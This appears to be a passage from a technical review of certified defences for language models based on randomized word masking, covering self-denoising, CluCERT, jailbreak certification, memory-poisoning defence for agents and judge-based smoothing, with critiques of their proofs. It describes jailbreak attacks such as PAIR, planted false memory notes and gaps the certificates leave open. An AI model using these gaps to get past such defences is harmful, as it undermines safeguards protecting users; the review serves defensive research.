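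Zhang and colleagues respond with self-denoising, in which the language model repairs each masked copy before classifying it. They give their model, Alpaca, a few worked examples and an instruction to replace each [MASK] with a suitable word. At masking rates of 70% and above, too little context remains to guess the words, so the method deletes the masks instead. Filling in and deleting the masks both use only the masked copy, so the guarantee still holds. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports the same classification results and adds tests on harmful prompts.

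The certificates cover replacing up to a given percentage of a text's words with any other words. They were computed for 100 test texts, using 500 masked copies of each. With up to 5% of the words replaced, Zhang and colleagues report that self-denoising's certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST2 and 26.3% higher on AG News, with untuned Alpaca as the base model for both methods. These must be relative gains, because certified accuracy on 100 texts is always a whole number of percentage points.

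Percentages make the budgets look larger than they are. In a 43-word news item, 5% is two words. In a 19-word film sentence, it is slightly less than one word, so the certificate does not cover even one changed word.

The masking rates that worked best on validation texts reflect this. On AG News, the best rate for self-denoising was 50% for budgets of 1% and 2%, which come to less than one word in an average item. From 3% upwards it was between 70% and 90%. On SST2 it was 20% or 30% up to a budget of 4%, and between 70% and 90% from 5% upwards. The best rate thus jumps above one half at about the point where the certificate has to cover a whole word, as one would expect. (It also suggests that Zhang and colleagues' program did not share RanMASK's loop error, which would have given one-word radii at light masking.)

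But when 70% or more of the words are masked, the method deletes the masks. So for texts of average length, nearly all the certificates that cover at least one word came from deleting masks, and the language model's predictions of the missing words contributed little or nothing. The method seems to outperform RanMASK because Alpaca classifies a few words more accurately on their own than scattered among [MASK] symbols. Huang and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the advantage of word deletion on long reviews.

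Zhang and colleagues refer to RanMASK's algorithm for the certification, so their radii probably also use p in place of β and need the same correction.

Filling the gaps did help against actual attacks, although the researchers masked only 5% of the words in these tests, too few to provide a certificate. On 200 AG News texts under DeepWordBug, Alpaca's accuracy was 58.5% without a defence, 58.0% with RanMASK and 70.0% with self-denoising. On SST2, the figures were 52.0%, 52.5% and 64.5%. Filling the gaps adds a second model call for each copy, and both papers list running time as their main limitation.

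### CluCERT and the hidden words

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to make the repair step faster and more faithful to the original meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The method masks random words in this shortened text and fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, mainly from the WordNet dictionary.
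3. It groups the resulting 1,000 copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. A language model labels the remaining copies, and the most common label wins.

Looking up synonyms needs no language model, and Wang and colleagues estimate that their method prepares and labels the 1,000 copies about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising. They tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. The third, GSM8K, consists of mathematical word problems, and the label is the final numerical answer. Wang and colleagues gave the two rival methods the same shortened texts and report the following average certified radii, measured in words.

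| Dataset | RanMASK | Self-denoising | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Wang and colleagues state that their certificate covers replacing words with any others, but their implementation breaks an assumption of the proof. The proof assumes that the original and attacked texts give identical copies whenever every replaced word is masked. This holds under their formal definition, where the filling depends only on the visible words. The implementation, however, fills the gap left by "worthless" with a synonym of "worthless". The attacker's choice of words can therefore affect every copy, and Δ no longer limits the damage.

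Shortening the text causes a separate problem because the language model uses the whole text to rank its words. Replacing one word may change which others it keeps, so two originals that differ in one word could give shortened texts that differ in several. Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the shortened text, so it may not hold when an attacker changes the full text.

The rule also covers only what happens to each copy by itself, whereas grouping compares the copies with one another. Suppose the largest group has 520 copies, most of them labelled positive, and the other has 480, most of them labelled negative. An attack that moves 30 copies from the first group to the second affects only 3% of the copies, but it makes the negative group larger, so the method keeps that group instead and the label changes. A sound filter would decide on each copy separately, without looking at the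 hidden words, and count a discarded copy as a vote for no label. However, the purpose of grouping is to raise p, which such a filter could never do.

Wang and colleagues also replace a worst-case factor in their bound with p, assuming that the attacked positions are unrelated to the classifier's predictions. CluCERT's radii are therefore not guarantees against arbitrary substitutions. A guarantee limited to synonyms might be possible, but it would need a proof like the one Ye and colleagues gave for SAFER. CluCERT may still be a useful defence in practice. On AG News, with the language model Vicuna, the TextBugger attack succeeded in 29.8% of cases against CluCERT, 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK.

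It isn't clear that the stated certificate is desirable for GSM8K, because a radius of one would require the model to give the same answer even if "three apples" became "seven apples".

### Prompts and an agent's memory

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same counting argument more directly to language models. It masks each token, the unit of text a model processes, independently with probability ρ. It finds the worst attack by solving a packing problem, and arrives at the same bound, 1 − ρ^d, that Scholten and colleagues found for graphs.

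*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to obtain harmful answers that a model would otherwise refuse. It divides the prompt into structural tokens, which it assumes an attacker can't change, and semantic tokens, which carry the content. The radius counts only changes to semantic tokens. Structural tokens stay visible in every copy, which can improve the certificate because they help the base classifier without adding to Δ. The certificate depends on the assumption that attackers can't change these tokens, because such a change would affect every copy.

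Both certificates count tokens and assume a fixed length, so they don't cover a misspelling that splits into more tokens than the original word. They also don't cover the many jailbreaks that lengthen the prompt by adding a string to the end.

*SMSR* (2026) protects an agent, a language model that stores notes from past sessions and retrieves the relevant ones to answer new queries. It randomly hides whole notes instead of single words, to defend against an attacker who may have planted a limited number of false notes among the candidates for retrieval. If two of 20 candidates are false and each copy shows three, Δ is 0.28, so the two false notes can affect at most 28% of the votes. Hiding whole notes also avoids the problem with insertions, because a false note counts as one unit however many words it contains.

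### When the output is free text

The certificates described so far apply to labels or rankings. A language model answering an open question rarely gives exactly the same answer to two masked copies of it, so if each distinct answer counted as a label, no label would have a majority. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second model sort the answers into classes. The classes may be "harmful" and "harmless", the possible commands to a robot, or groups of answers with the same meaning.

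They add noise to images and leave noise on words to future work, but the idea also applies to masking. The language model and the judge together form a base classifier if the judge reads only the answer and the masked copy. The certificate then covers the majority verdict, but the wording of the answer may still change. The defender could also pick one answer from a first batch of masked copies and count how many answers from a second batch have the same meaning.

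The judge may be wrong, and Seferis and colleagues give a correction for this. If the judge errs with probability ε and q is the lower limit on the share of verdicts for a class, the true share is at least

(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.93 and ε = 0.05, this gives 0.978. They also show that q is a safe lower limit when q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5. Both results assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. If 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge mislabels a fifth of the harmful ones but none of the harmless ones, it will call 56% of the answers harmless. The majority verdict is then wrong, and a larger sample won't reveal the error.

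In their jailbreak tests, Ji and colleagues mask ten copies of a prompt, have Vicuna answer each one, and use a judge to decide by majority vote whether the answers are harmful. The user receives a random answer from those that match the verdict. They tested 50 harmful requests with PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt up to 20 times in response to the defended model's answers. Vicuna recognised and refused 28% of the requests without a defence, 66% with RanMASK at 30% masking, and 68% with self-denoising, which is one request more than RanMASK. The masking is too light to give a certificate. The judge's instructions also have a space for the prompt, and inserting the unmasked prompt there would break the rule that only masked text may be used.

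Masking enough words to obtain a certificate would make many requests unreadable. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Vicuna replied that it didn't understand some prompts even at 30% masking. They counted these replies as failures of the defence, but a judge of harmfulness would accept them. If 90% of a short request were hidden, nearly every answer would be harmless, so the certificate could reach its maximum even though the system no longer answered ordinary questions.

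A defender could avoid this by using masked copies only to decide whether to answer, and giving the language model the full prompt if the request passes. The certificate would then cover the decision to answer, but not the answer itself.
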